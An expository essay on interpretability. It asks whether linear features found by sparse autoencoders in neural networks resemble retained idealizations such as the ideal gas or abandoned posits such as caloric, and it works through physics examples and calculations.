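# Retained and abandoned idealizations in physics as precedents for linear features in neural networks

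## The question, and what a linear feature decomposition claims

Physicists still teach the ideal gas and calculate with it, although the molecules of every real gas take up room and attract one another, and those of an ideal gas do neither. They have abandoned caloric, a weightless fluid that many chemists of the late eighteenth century believed was heat and flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Both models gave good predictions, and both were false as descriptions. Physicists kept the ideal gas as a simplified account of real gases, but replaced caloric with a theory that involves different entities.

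When a model succeeds without being exact, we can ask whether its error comes from simplifying real things or from positing things that don't exist. A model's *target* is the real system that people use it to describe, such as the air in a tyre. Its *ontology* is the kinds of thing that exist if the model is right. The ontology of the ideal gas model contains molecules, and that of the caloric theory contains a fluid.

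The question has become pressing in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often describe a network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features", a description that is useful but leaves out part of the activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, but thought the recurrence of similar features in different networks suggested that features exist beyond any single network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list an "ontology question" among the field's open problems, and warn that an interpretable stand-in for a network may contain features that the network does not. In physics, similar questions have been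 settled both ways, and philosophers have begun to draw on such cases. In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, Votsis argues that methods for studying how scientific concepts change could carry over to the features of networks, and vice versa.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the *activation*, and passes it on. Each number is the output of one neuron. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A list of 512 numbers defines a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so it has a length and a direction.

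The simplest way to read an activation, neuron by neuron, often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are fixed mixtures of neurons, such as 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. A *linear feature* is a direction that represents one property of the input, and the amount of the activation along that direction gives the property's strength.

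*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. Only this last step is linear, and the network may use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out, for example, whether a text is sarcastic. Part of the paper's evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect directions, which is that most of the arithmetic a network performs is linear.

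A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they called *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others whose directions overlap with it also appear faintly present.

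*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 when present and the other subtracts 1, so the sign shows which is present. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in ten thousand. At that rate, a readout that takes the positive part for one feature and the negative part for the other recovers about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare and the readout can filter out small or wrong-signed values.

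Elhage and colleagues checked whether training leads to such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then restore them. When the network had to compress five features into two numbers and the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When all five were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. They conjectured from this that networks in use noisily simulate a much larger network that has a neuron for every feature and no interference. That larger network is imaginary, like the ideal gas. They also cautioned that it was very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks.

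### The formula and the sparse autoencoder

If a real layer does hold features in superposition, someone who wants to read it has to recover directions that nobody knows in advance. Bricken and colleagues started from an equation for a single activation **x**:

**x** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ + **e**

Here **b** is the bias, an offset that is the same for every input. Each **d** is a direction of length one, and each f is a single number, the strength of that feature on this input. The error **e** is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. There are more directions than neurons, so infinitely many sets of strengths can rebuild the same activation. Requiring most of the strengths to be zero on any one input narrows the choice.

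To estimate the directions, researchers record a large number of activations and train a second, smaller network on them, a *sparse autoencoder*. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero; the outcome is the list of strengths. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds the bias. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make this quantity small, on average over the recorded activations:

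(squared length of **e**) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises error in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises the features' strengths, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that raising λ drives more strengths to zero and loses information, while lowering it rebuilds the activation more accurately but uses more features at once, which makes the result harder to interpret.

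The objective penalizes the sum of the strengths rather than the number of nonzero strengths. The count would measure sparsity more directly, but it does not change under small adjustments, so it can't guide a training method that works by making them. Directions must have length one because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its strengths and lengthen its directions to match, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity. Barez and colleagues give both reasons. They also describe later designs, such as the top-k autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

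Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a 512-neuron layer in a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion recorded activations and studied one with 4,096 directions most closely. They deliberately chose a simple encoder because stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder built much like the network's own layers should be able to extract roughly what the network can. Shi and colleagues report that later work repeated this argument without testing it.

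### A worked example

Take a layer with two neurons and an invented dictionary of three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for program code and (0.6, 0.8) for mentions of a dog. Each has length one, and the third overlaps both of the others. Let the bias be (1, 1). An English sentence about a dog produces the activation (4.2, 4.9). Five units of the dog direction account for most of it:

(4.2, 4.9) = (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.1)

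The last pair is the error, with squared length 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The activation without the bias is (3.2, 3.9), with squared length 25.45, so the error's squared length is about 0.2% of that.

If we measure French by the component of (3.2, 3.9) along the French direction, we get 3.2, even though the sentence contains no French. Of that, 5 × 0.6 = 3 is interference from the overlap with the dog direction, and 0.2 comes from the error. An encoder has to learn to discount both.

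The same dictionary also allows sums with no error. The table gives the training objective for three candidate sums at two settings of λ; lower is better.

| Strengths | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Dog 4.875, French 0.275 | 0 | 5.15 | 0.515 | 5.15 |
| French 3.2, code 3.9 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 7.1 |

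At λ = 1, the dog direction alone scores best of the three descriptions, but at λ = 0.1 the best one adds a small French component. The researcher's choice of λ therefore changes which features count as present, even though the activation and the dictionary stay the same. In practice, λ also affects the dictionary, because the autoencoder learns its directions under the same penalty.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If only the dog direction is in use, a strength of 5.04 gives the smallest error, but at λ = 1 a strength of 4.54 gives the lowest score, 4.84. Researchers call this shrinkage, and avoiding it was one motive for the top-k design.

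### What the decomposition says exists

A sparse autoencoder decomposes the activity of a trained network, usually at one layer. The ontology of the decomposition consists of features that are discrete, one-dimensional and additive. Features are discrete because the dictionary is a list of separate entries, such as one for French and another for dogs. They are one-dimensional because a single number fully describes a feature on a given input, so a property that needs two coordinates, such as a position on a map, has to be split among several features. They are additive because each feature contributes the same direction whatever else is present, so a dog adds the same direction in a French sentence as in an English one. The error is whatever these features leave over, and it is not part of the ontology.

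Shi and colleagues point out that the method also assumes that few features are active at a time, that each can be captured within a single layer, and that the data determine a unique dictionary. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold, so its output alone cannot confirm the ontology built into the method.

The word "feature" is part of the difficulty. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that it sometimes refers to a component inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve. The question of whether features exist is about the component, since it is not in dispute that inputs contain curves and dogs. Barez and colleagues use the word for the component and define it broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space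 that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Under this definition, the claim that features are straight directions is a further hypothesis, which in its weak form applies to some concepts and in its strong form to all.

### Three claims about features

People who report features in a network may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

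The most modest claim is that some dictionary can reconstruct the activations from a few active directions with a small error, and that people can recognise what many of the directions represent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual evidence from sparse autoencoders supports only this claim. It shows that a sparse set of directions fits the training data, but not that the set is unique. Being able to read a property from the activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear map can read a broad range of properties even from the activations of networks with random, untrained weights.

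A second claim is that the directions are useful. Bricken and colleagues hoped to monitor a network for particular features and to change its behaviour predictably by altering their strengths. Testing this requires an intervention, and Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing its activations makes it refuse more often, the result shows that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the edited direction is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold against new attempts to bypass it. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures involved.

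The claim with the largest consequences is that the network computes with these directions. An Alignment Forum post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, reports that researchers asked to define features tend to call them the computational primitives of the algorithm that the network implements. It objects that there may be no unique, clean algorithm. An essay on the same forum, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes the view behind the definition, which is that the real network is messy in its details but approximates an "ideal model" in which neatly interpretable features act on one another. To support a claim of this kind, a feature-based account would have to predict how the network's internals and behaviour respond to changes that nobody used to fit the account. Shi and colleagues rank this kind of prediction highest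 among their six grades of evidence.

A neuron can be a good detector of a feature and still matter very little to what the model does. In one experiment, researchers located single neurons that detect French text in language models of different sizes. Deleting one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Williams and colleagues question an assumption that often accompanies the claim about computation, that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, its cells and its molecules, and no single level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose, and two different dictionaries might both meet this standard. This argument weakens the case for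 requiring a unique decomposition more than the case for asking whether a proposed feature exists, since a biologist who accepts all three levels can still deny that a proposed organ is there.

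## Idealization, approximation and error: the frictionless plane and the ideal gas

A dictionary of linear features almost never reconstructs an activation exactly, just as the ideal gas law almost never gives the exact pressure of a real gas. A model's inexactness does not show whether it describes real things. Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2011) distinguishes two ways of describing a system inexactly. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target system. An *idealization* is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the difference with a pendulum on a wall. We approximate if we say that it takes roughly two seconds to swing, but we idealize if we reason about it using a second, ideal pendulum with a weightless string and all its mass at one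 point.

Norton sets no general limit on how inexact either may be, since whether a 10% error matters depends on the purpose. The second system needs to resemble the target only in the respects that matter. In his example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

### A body falling through air

Norton illustrates the distinction with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Gravity adds speed at a constant rate g, and the medium removes speed in proportion to the speed v that the body already has:

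dv/dt = g − kv

The friction coefficient k measures how strongly the medium resists. The solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

so the body approaches a steady speed of g/k. To see what happens early in the fall, we replace the exponential with its power series, 1 − kt + k²t²/2 − k³t³/6 + … The ones cancel, and multiplying by g/k leaves

v(t) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term is nearly right for the early part of the fall. Suppose g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second. After one second the body moves at 9.33 metres per second, and the first term gives 9.80, which is 5% too high. Adding the second term gives 9.31. After ten seconds the body moves at 61.9 metres per second, and the first term gives 98, which is 58% too high. The accuracy depends on the product kt, so even when k is small, the first term eventually becomes inaccurate.

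The equation v = gt is an approximation when it describes only a body falling through air. But we can also imagine a second body of the same mass, falling under the same gravity in a vacuum. The equation is exactly true of this second body, so the second body is an idealization of the first. Norton calls the step from approximation to idealization *promotion*. The reverse step, *demotion*, discards the imaginary body and keeps only the equation.

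Both readings predict the same speed, but promotion commits us to more, because the body in the vacuum has further properties, such as never reaching a steady speed. We need a reason before we attribute any of them to the body in air. The same step occurs in work on neural networks. Writing an activation as a sum of features and dropping the error term gives an approximation. Elhage and colleagues went further by conjecturing that a network simulates a larger one with a neuron for every feature. That larger network is a second system, and a small error in the sum does not show that it has the properties they gave it.

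### Limits that no system has

Promotion can also fail outright. A colony of bacteria that keeps doubling follows the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), where n is the number of bacteria and k is now the growth rate. The law is inexact because a colony contains a whole number of bacteria and the formula almost never gives a whole number. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but the law can't describe the growth of an infinite colony, because the equation then reduces to "infinity = infinity".

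Norton uses three growing shapes to show what can go wrong. In each case we follow the ratio of surface area to volume.

Cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and inserting a cylinder of length a between the halves makes a capsule. Its area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of area to volume is 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it approaches 2 as a grows. The capsule approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule, at least for this property.

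A sphere of radius r has surface area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. Zero is a good approximation to the ratio for a huge sphere, but no sphere in the series has that ratio. There is also no infinite sphere at the end of the series that could have it, because a sphere consists of the points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from any other.

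Finally, stretching the original sphere along one axis only turns it into an ellipsoid that reaches a distance a either side of its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3 and, as a grows, its area approaches π²a, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid approaches the same infinite cylinder as the capsule did, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15% too low. Making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error, because an ellipsoid, unlike a cylinder, tapers however long it is, and its narrower parts have more surface for their volume.

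Physicists run into the same difficulty when they treat a gas or a crystal as if it contained infinitely many particles, which often simplifies the mathematics. Every finite row of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but Norton shows that an infinite row can start moving without a cause or a source of energy unless physicists add a condition that rules out such motion. A good limiting value therefore justifies an idealization only if a limiting system exists and has the property in question.

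### Abstraction and error

Leaving something out is different again, and philosophers usually call it *abstraction*. If we describe where a falling stone is at each moment and never mention its colour, everything we have said is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model of the planets that describes only their positions over time. The same model may also idealize, by treating each planet as a perfect sphere with its mass arranged symmetrically.

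Usage varies, and some philosophers still call it abstraction when the neglected factor makes a difference. The line between abstraction and idealization can also be hard to draw in practice, because an equation with no term for the air may leave open whether there is any or may imply that there is none. It helps to ask whether including the missing factor would have changed the answer. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, reports two examples from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose 1985 paper on Galileo shaped much of the later discussion. A model of the solar system can leave open whether the sun is solid or gaseous, since this makes no difference to its gravitational pull. The usual calculation also treats the sun as at rest, although its motion affects the planets' paths. McMullin counted both as idealizations, but only the second puts something false into the calculation.

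Idealization differs from error in that the idealizer knows the assumption is false. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, discusses the orbit of Uranus, which astronomers predicted wrongly before the discovery of Neptune because they assumed that no planet lay beyond Uranus. If they believed the assumption, it was an error. A student who leaves Neptune out today to save work uses the same equations but is idealizing.

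Whether a model is an idealization or an error therefore depends on what its users believe, which can't be what distinguishes the ideal gas from caloric. The chemists who believed in caloric were mistaken, but an engineer who knows that this fluid doesn't exist could still calculate with it as a deliberate fiction. Norton's definition doesn't exclude caloric either, since it allows the second system to be imaginary. He notes that realists, who hold that successful theories describe real things, can treat caloric theory as an idealization of thermodynamics for cases in which no heat turns into work or work into heat.

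Jones borrows a more useful distinction from the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, between describing a real thing inaccurately and describing something that does not exist. Kepler's laws are inaccurate about real planets, which pull on one another and so do not move in perfect ellipses. Maxwell's hypotheses were about the ether, which does not exist.

Ladyman doubts that we can tell the two situations apart by inspecting the false assumption itself. Thermodynamics accepts the idea of a perfectly reversible heat engine, which nobody can build, but rejects as impossible a machine whose only effect is to turn heat completely into work. Compatibility with the laws of nature does not clearly explain the difference, because the laws themselves contain idealizations and physicists freely reason about frictionless pistons, which the laws also seem to rule out.

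### Putting friction back

McMullin's approach was to compare the idealized model with a less idealized one. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes his *de-idealization* as removing simplifying assumptions in a targeted way, or adding back features that the model ignored. The simplest case is an object sliding down a slope.

Put a block of mass m on a plane at an angle θ to the horizontal. Its weight mg has a part mg sin θ that pulls it down the slope and a part mg cos θ that presses it into the surface. The surface pushes back with a force equal to the second part. Sliding friction is a fraction μ of that push, and it acts up the slope. The net force down the slope is therefore mg sin θ − μmg cos θ, and dividing by the mass gives

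acceleration = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

The fraction μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two surfaces and can be measured with a block and a slope. As μ goes to zero, the acceleration goes to g sin θ. A block on a frictionless plane is the limiting system and has exactly this acceleration, so the approximation can be promoted to an idealization.

On a slope of 30 degrees, the frictionless acceleration is 4.9 metres per second squared. Friction reduces it by 17% if the coefficient of friction μ is 0.1, by 1.7% if μ is 0.01 and by 0.17% if μ is 0.001. On a slope of angle θ, the fractional reduction is μ/tan θ, so it depends on the angle as well as the surface. At 2 degrees, a μ of 0.01 reduces the acceleration by 29%.

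The coefficient μ provides a *controlled limit*, meaning that we can measure it and that the accurate description becomes the idealized one as it shrinks to zero. No real plane has μ equal to zero, but we can measure μ for several planes, use the formula to predict how far each will depart from the ideal, and check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ronald Laymon's account of idealization similarly requires a system's behaviour to get closer to the ideal as its properties do. Norton's ellipsoids show that getting closer is not enough by itself. As they lengthen, their ratio of area to volume falls steadily towards the cylinder's ratio of 2, but it never drops below about 2.36.

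Galileo understood this procedure, although he had no coefficient of friction. In his dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), he assumes that a body gains the same speed going down any plane of the same height, however steep. One speaker accepts this on condition that the planes are hard and smooth, the ball is perfectly round, and all resistance is removed. Galileo needed this condition because, as the formula above shows, the final speed of a sliding block depends only on the height when there is no friction. Friction makes the block arrive more slowly on a shallower plane, because it has further to slide and presses harder on the surface.

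To approximate a frictionless plane, Galileo cut a straight, smooth, polished groove in a wooden beam about 12 cubits long, lined it with polished parchment, and rolled a hard, smooth bronze ball down it. McMullin called this causal idealization, in which "the physical world itself is consciously simplified" (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). He contrasted it with construct idealization, in which the scientist simplifies the description but not the apparatus.

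The polishing could bring the ball's motion closer to Galileo's law that distance grows with the square of the time, but not to the acceleration of a frictionless slide, g sin θ. A solid ball that rolls down a flat slope without slipping accelerates at five-sevenths of that value, because part of the energy goes into making it spin. Reducing the remaining resistance does not change this fraction as long as the ball keeps rolling without slipping.

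Galileo's argument about free fall has the same structure, with the medium's resistance in place of friction. He reported that a marble egg sinks through water a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg, but that in air the two finish a fall of twenty cubits less than four finger-breadths apart. Gold sinks in mercury and lead floats, yet in air they fall at nearly the same speed. He could not produce a vacuum, so he proposed comparing denser media with rarer ones. If the differences in speed kept shrinking and almost vanished in the rarest medium, he thought it "highly probable" that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a vacuum.

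Later experiments came much closer to a perfect vacuum. *Idealisation*, a chapter of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, describes a demonstration in a NASA test chamber from which pumps had removed all but about two grams of air. That was still enough to ruffle a falling feather slightly. Decades earlier, in 1971, the Apollo 15 crew had come closer still with a test on the Moon, where a similar volume would contain about a hundredth of a microgram of gas.

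### Van der Waals and the real gas

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), T is measured from absolute zero, and R is a constant that is the same for every gas. According to Jones, the law is exactly true when the molecules have mass but no size, move at random, exert no forces on one another, and lose no energy when they collide.

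In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik stresses the difference between these assumptions and the law they yield. No gas consists of points, so that assumption does not describe a molecule even roughly, but the law is close to the truth for many gases. Laplace also derived the gas laws without these assumptions, from caloric, so the law's accuracy alone is poor evidence for molecules.

Textbooks often state the limits of the ideal gas law loosely. Jones quotes one that restricts it to low densities and another that restricts it to temperatures around room temperature and pressures of about one atmosphere or less. Someone working at 50 atmospheres can tell from these limits that the law may fail, but not how large the error would be.

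The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals supplied what was missing. In his dissertation of 1873 he tried to account for the departures of real gases from the simple gas laws, as Montelius (1910), in *Award ceremony speech*, recalled when van der Waals received the Nobel Prize. His equation is

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b corrects for the size of the molecules. Each molecule keeps the others out of the space around it, which leaves them less room to move. b is the volume that each mole makes unavailable. With less room, the molecules hit the walls more often, which raises the pressure.

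The constant a corrects for the attraction between molecules. A molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours behind it and none in front, so they pull it back and it hits with less force. The pull on each molecule and the number of molecules hitting the wall both increase with the density of the gas, n/V, so the correction depends on the square of n/V. Both constants differ from gas to gas, and physicists obtain them from measurements.

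For carbon dioxide, the standard values are about 3.64 L²·bar/mol² for a and 0.0427 L/mol for b. The table uses them for one mole at 320 K (about 47 °C).

| Pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide at 320 K | In 22.4 litres | In 0.5 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.188 bar | 53.2 bar |
| Corrected for the size of the molecules | 1.190 bar | 58.2 bar |
| Corrected for size and attraction | 1.183 bar | 43.6 bar |
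| Change from the ideal law | −0.4% | −18% |

The ideal law is good enough for most purposes in the larger container, which has roughly the volume a mole of gas occupies at everyday pressures, but it badly overstates the pressure in the smaller one. For carbon dioxide at this temperature, the error stays within 1% up to about 2.8 bar and within 5% up to about 14 bar. We can use the correction to calculate this pressure limit in advance for a given gas, temperature and required accuracy.

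Luo and Chua treat the step from the ideal gas law to van der Waals's equation as the classic case of de-idealization within a single family of equations, the strictest form of checking they discuss. The ideal gas law is van der Waals's equation with a and b both set to zero. They add that the limit of small a and b corresponds to low pressures and high temperatures.

An experimenter can expand or heat carbon dioxide but cannot change its a or b. Expansion lowers the density, which makes the unavailable volume nb a smaller share of V and weakens the attraction relative to the ideal pressure. At zero density there would be no gas left, just as Norton's sequence of growing spheres has no final member. The ideal gas law is exactly true of the system we get by holding the density fixed and letting a and b go to zero. Real gases can approach this system's behaviour, but they do not become it because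 their a and b stay fixed.

A small total error can hide two false assumptions whose effects happen to offset each other. In van der Waals's equation, the corrections for molecular size and attraction have opposite signs, and attraction matters less as the temperature rises. For carbon dioxide, the two corrections come close to cancelling at a little over 1,000 K. For a mole in half a litre at that temperature, the equation gives a correction of about +9.3% for size and −8.5% for attraction, so the ideal law is wrong by only 0.8%, even though the molecules are as large as before and attract one another as strongly. We would discover this only by varying the temperature or by measuring the two effects separately.

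### Corrections in order

Physicists can also correct the ideal law without adopting van der Waals's picture of a molecule. If V is now the volume of a single mole, the *virial expansion* is

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. The coefficient B accounts for the forces between pairs of molecules, C for the effects of three together, and so on. The coefficients depend on the gas and the temperature, and physicists measure them or calculate them from the forces. Like the series for the falling body, this one starts with the idealized result and adds terms in order.

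Van der Waals's equation gives one set of values for the coefficients, with B equal to b − a/RT and C equal to b². For carbon dioxide at 320 K, B is −0.094 litres per mole. When a mole occupies 22.4 litres, the first correction is −0.42% and the next is less than a thousandth of 1%. At half a litre, the first three corrections are −18.8%, +0.7% and +0.06%, so two terms are enough. At a tenth of a litre, they are −94%, +18% and +8%. We can see from the size of these terms that cutting the series short no longer makes sense at that density.

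Van der Waals's own model is an idealization. It treats molecules as featureless hard spheres that attract weakly at a distance, whereas a molecule of carbon dioxide is three atoms in a row. The model correctly predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid, which an ideal gas never does, but its quantitative predictions are often inaccurate. At the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears, it predicts that PV/RT is 0.375 for every substance, but the measured value for carbon dioxide is about 0.27.

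Critics of McMullin have objected that nobody has ever finished de-idealizing a gas, if that means working back to a complete description of it. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, also question whether idealization is a process that scientists can reverse. As Luo and Chua report their argument, scientists rarely begin with the full situation and strip it down; they begin with a simple model and add to it. The gas laws support this, since they were in use long before van der Waals showed which assumptions they depended on. Luo and Chua accept both points but reply that checking an idealization requires only a model that is more realistic in the relevant respect. Van der Waals's equation is wrong about the shape of the molecule, but we can still use it to show that the ideal law is safe to use at one bar and unsafe at fifty.

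Potochnik asks why scientists still use the ideal gas law when they have better equations. She answers that its false assumptions bring out a pattern that more accurate treatments obscure. Halving the volume of any dilute gas at constant temperature very nearly doubles its pressure, and the sizes and attractions of its molecules make almost no difference. This seems right as an account of why people like the law, but to use it safely we also need the corrections, which show how dilute the gas has to be before those details stop mattering.

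Physicists corrected the ideal gas model by revising their description of molecules, first their size and attraction and later their shape and the detailed forces between them. They never had to give up the idea of molecules to get a better fit.

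## Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat: what it explained and what was dropped

Chemists and physicists used caloric for more than half a century to explain how heat behaves. Physicists later abandoned it, unlike the molecules of the ideal gas, but some of the results obtained with it are still in the textbooks. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier gave the theory its most influential form in 1789 in *Elements of Chemistry*, which attributed heat to a very subtle fluid that works its way between the particles of every body and pushes them apart.

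Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, list the properties attributed to caloric. It has no weight. Its total quantity never changes, so one body can gain caloric only if another loses it. Its particles repel one another and are attracted to particles of ordinary matter.

Lavoisier held that a body was solid, liquid or gas depending on the balance between the repulsion due to caloric and the attraction between the body's own particles. On this view, air was a vapour like steam. Morris, in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*, traces this idea to a manuscript of 1766 and argues that Lavoisier developed his early theory of heat mainly to support it. The idea also led Lavoisier to predict that if the Earth moved to a much colder region, at least part of the atmosphere would turn into liquids that nobody had ever seen. Experimenters liquefied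 oxygen and nitrogen about ninety years later.

Lavoisier wavered over whether the fluid was real. He found the phenomena hard to understand without a material substance, but he also wrote in *The Elements of Chemistry* that "we are not obliged to suppose this to be a real substance". He thought it enough to treat caloric as whatever caused repulsion. In an earlier passage that Votsis and Schurz quote, he and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had declined to say whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles. Yet in his last work, according to the lecture notes *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory of Heat*, he held that the fluid hypothesis explained experiments so easily that it could count as a truth.

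### Expansion and latent heat

The caloric theory's simplest success was explaining thermal expansion. *History and outlook of statistical physics* (Flamm, 1997) describes how caloric theorists pictured each particle of matter surrounded by an atmosphere of caloric. In this picture, two particles settle at the distance where the repulsion between their atmospheres balances the attraction between the particles. Heating a metal bar adds caloric, which strengthens the repulsion, so the particles settle further apart and the bar gets longer.

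Latent heat was harder for the caloric theory to explain. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black applied heat to melting ice and found that neither the ice nor the meltwater became warmer. Melting a gram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a gram of water by 80 degrees. If caloric can't be destroyed, the caloric that melted the ice must still be in the water. Black concluded that it had combined with the particles of water and no longer affected a thermometer. He called it latent and found that it came out again when the water froze.

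This conclusion fitted the facts, but Votsis and Schurz point out that Black had no independent evidence for the combination. His contemporary William Irvine explained latent heat differently. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares Irvine's idea to a bucket that widens. The width of the bucket is a body's capacity for caloric, and the level of caloric in it is the temperature. Melting increases the capacity, so the level would fall unless more caloric flowed in.

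We can check Irvine's version with arithmetic. He held that the caloric in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero. Ice needs about half as much heat per degree as water, so if the freezing point lies x degrees above absolute zero, a gram of ice holds 0.5x units of heat and a gram of water holds x. Melting a gram of ice takes 80 units, so x is 160. The true figure is 273. The rule does worse on boiling. Steam needs only about half as much heat per degree as water, so by his rule water should give off heat when it boils. Lavoisier and Laplace tried to calculate absolute zero this way in the early 1780s, and Morris reports that the results were inconclusive.

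### The speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a series of small compressions, and it travels faster the more strongly the air resists them. Newton calculated its speed from Boyle's law, which implies that reducing the volume of air by 1% at constant temperature raises its pressure by 1%. The answer was well below the measured speed. Acoustics Today (2009) notes that the third edition of his *Principia* gives both 979 feet per second and 1,142, which Newton reached by allowing for the size of the particles of air. Nobody knew that size, so he could choose an allowance that matched the measured speed.

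Laplace gave the real cause in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, which he presented in 1816. Compressing air warms it, and the compressions in a sound wave are too quick for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the sound travels faster. Laplace explained the warming in terms of caloric. When air is heated at constant pressure, it expands, and only some of the caloric raises its temperature while the rest becomes latent. Compressing the air releases the latent caloric.

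He concluded that Newton's speed has to be multiplied by the square root of a ratio, the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume. (Specific heat is the heat that warms a gram by one degree.)

| Speed of sound in air at 6 °C | Ratio of specific heats | Metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's formula | none used | 282.42 |
| Laplace's correction, 1816 | 1.5 | 345.45 |
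| Laplace's correction with the ratio measured in 1822 | 1.375 | 331.2 |
| Measurement by the French Academy, 1738 | 1.4254 would be needed | 337.18 |

Newton's figure was 16% too low, and Laplace's was about 2.5% too high. Callendar (1910) reports in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* that Gay-Lussac and Welter obtained the ratio in the third row by letting air expand suddenly. Their experiment did not involve sound, so it independently supported Laplace's correction.

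Callendar stresses that Laplace's theorem does not depend on what heat is. The argument below works whether or not heat is a fluid. If we cool air at 6 °C (279 degrees above absolute zero) at constant pressure until it shrinks by 1%, its temperature falls by 2.8 degrees. We then hold the volume fixed and put the same amount of heat back. Air needs less heat per degree at constant volume, so if the ratio of specific heats is 1.41, it warms by 3.9 degrees and its pressure rises by about 1.4%. The air is now 1% smaller and has neither gained nor lost heat overall. A sound wave that squeezed the air by 1% would also leave its heat unchanged and, for a change this small, would produce the same pressure.

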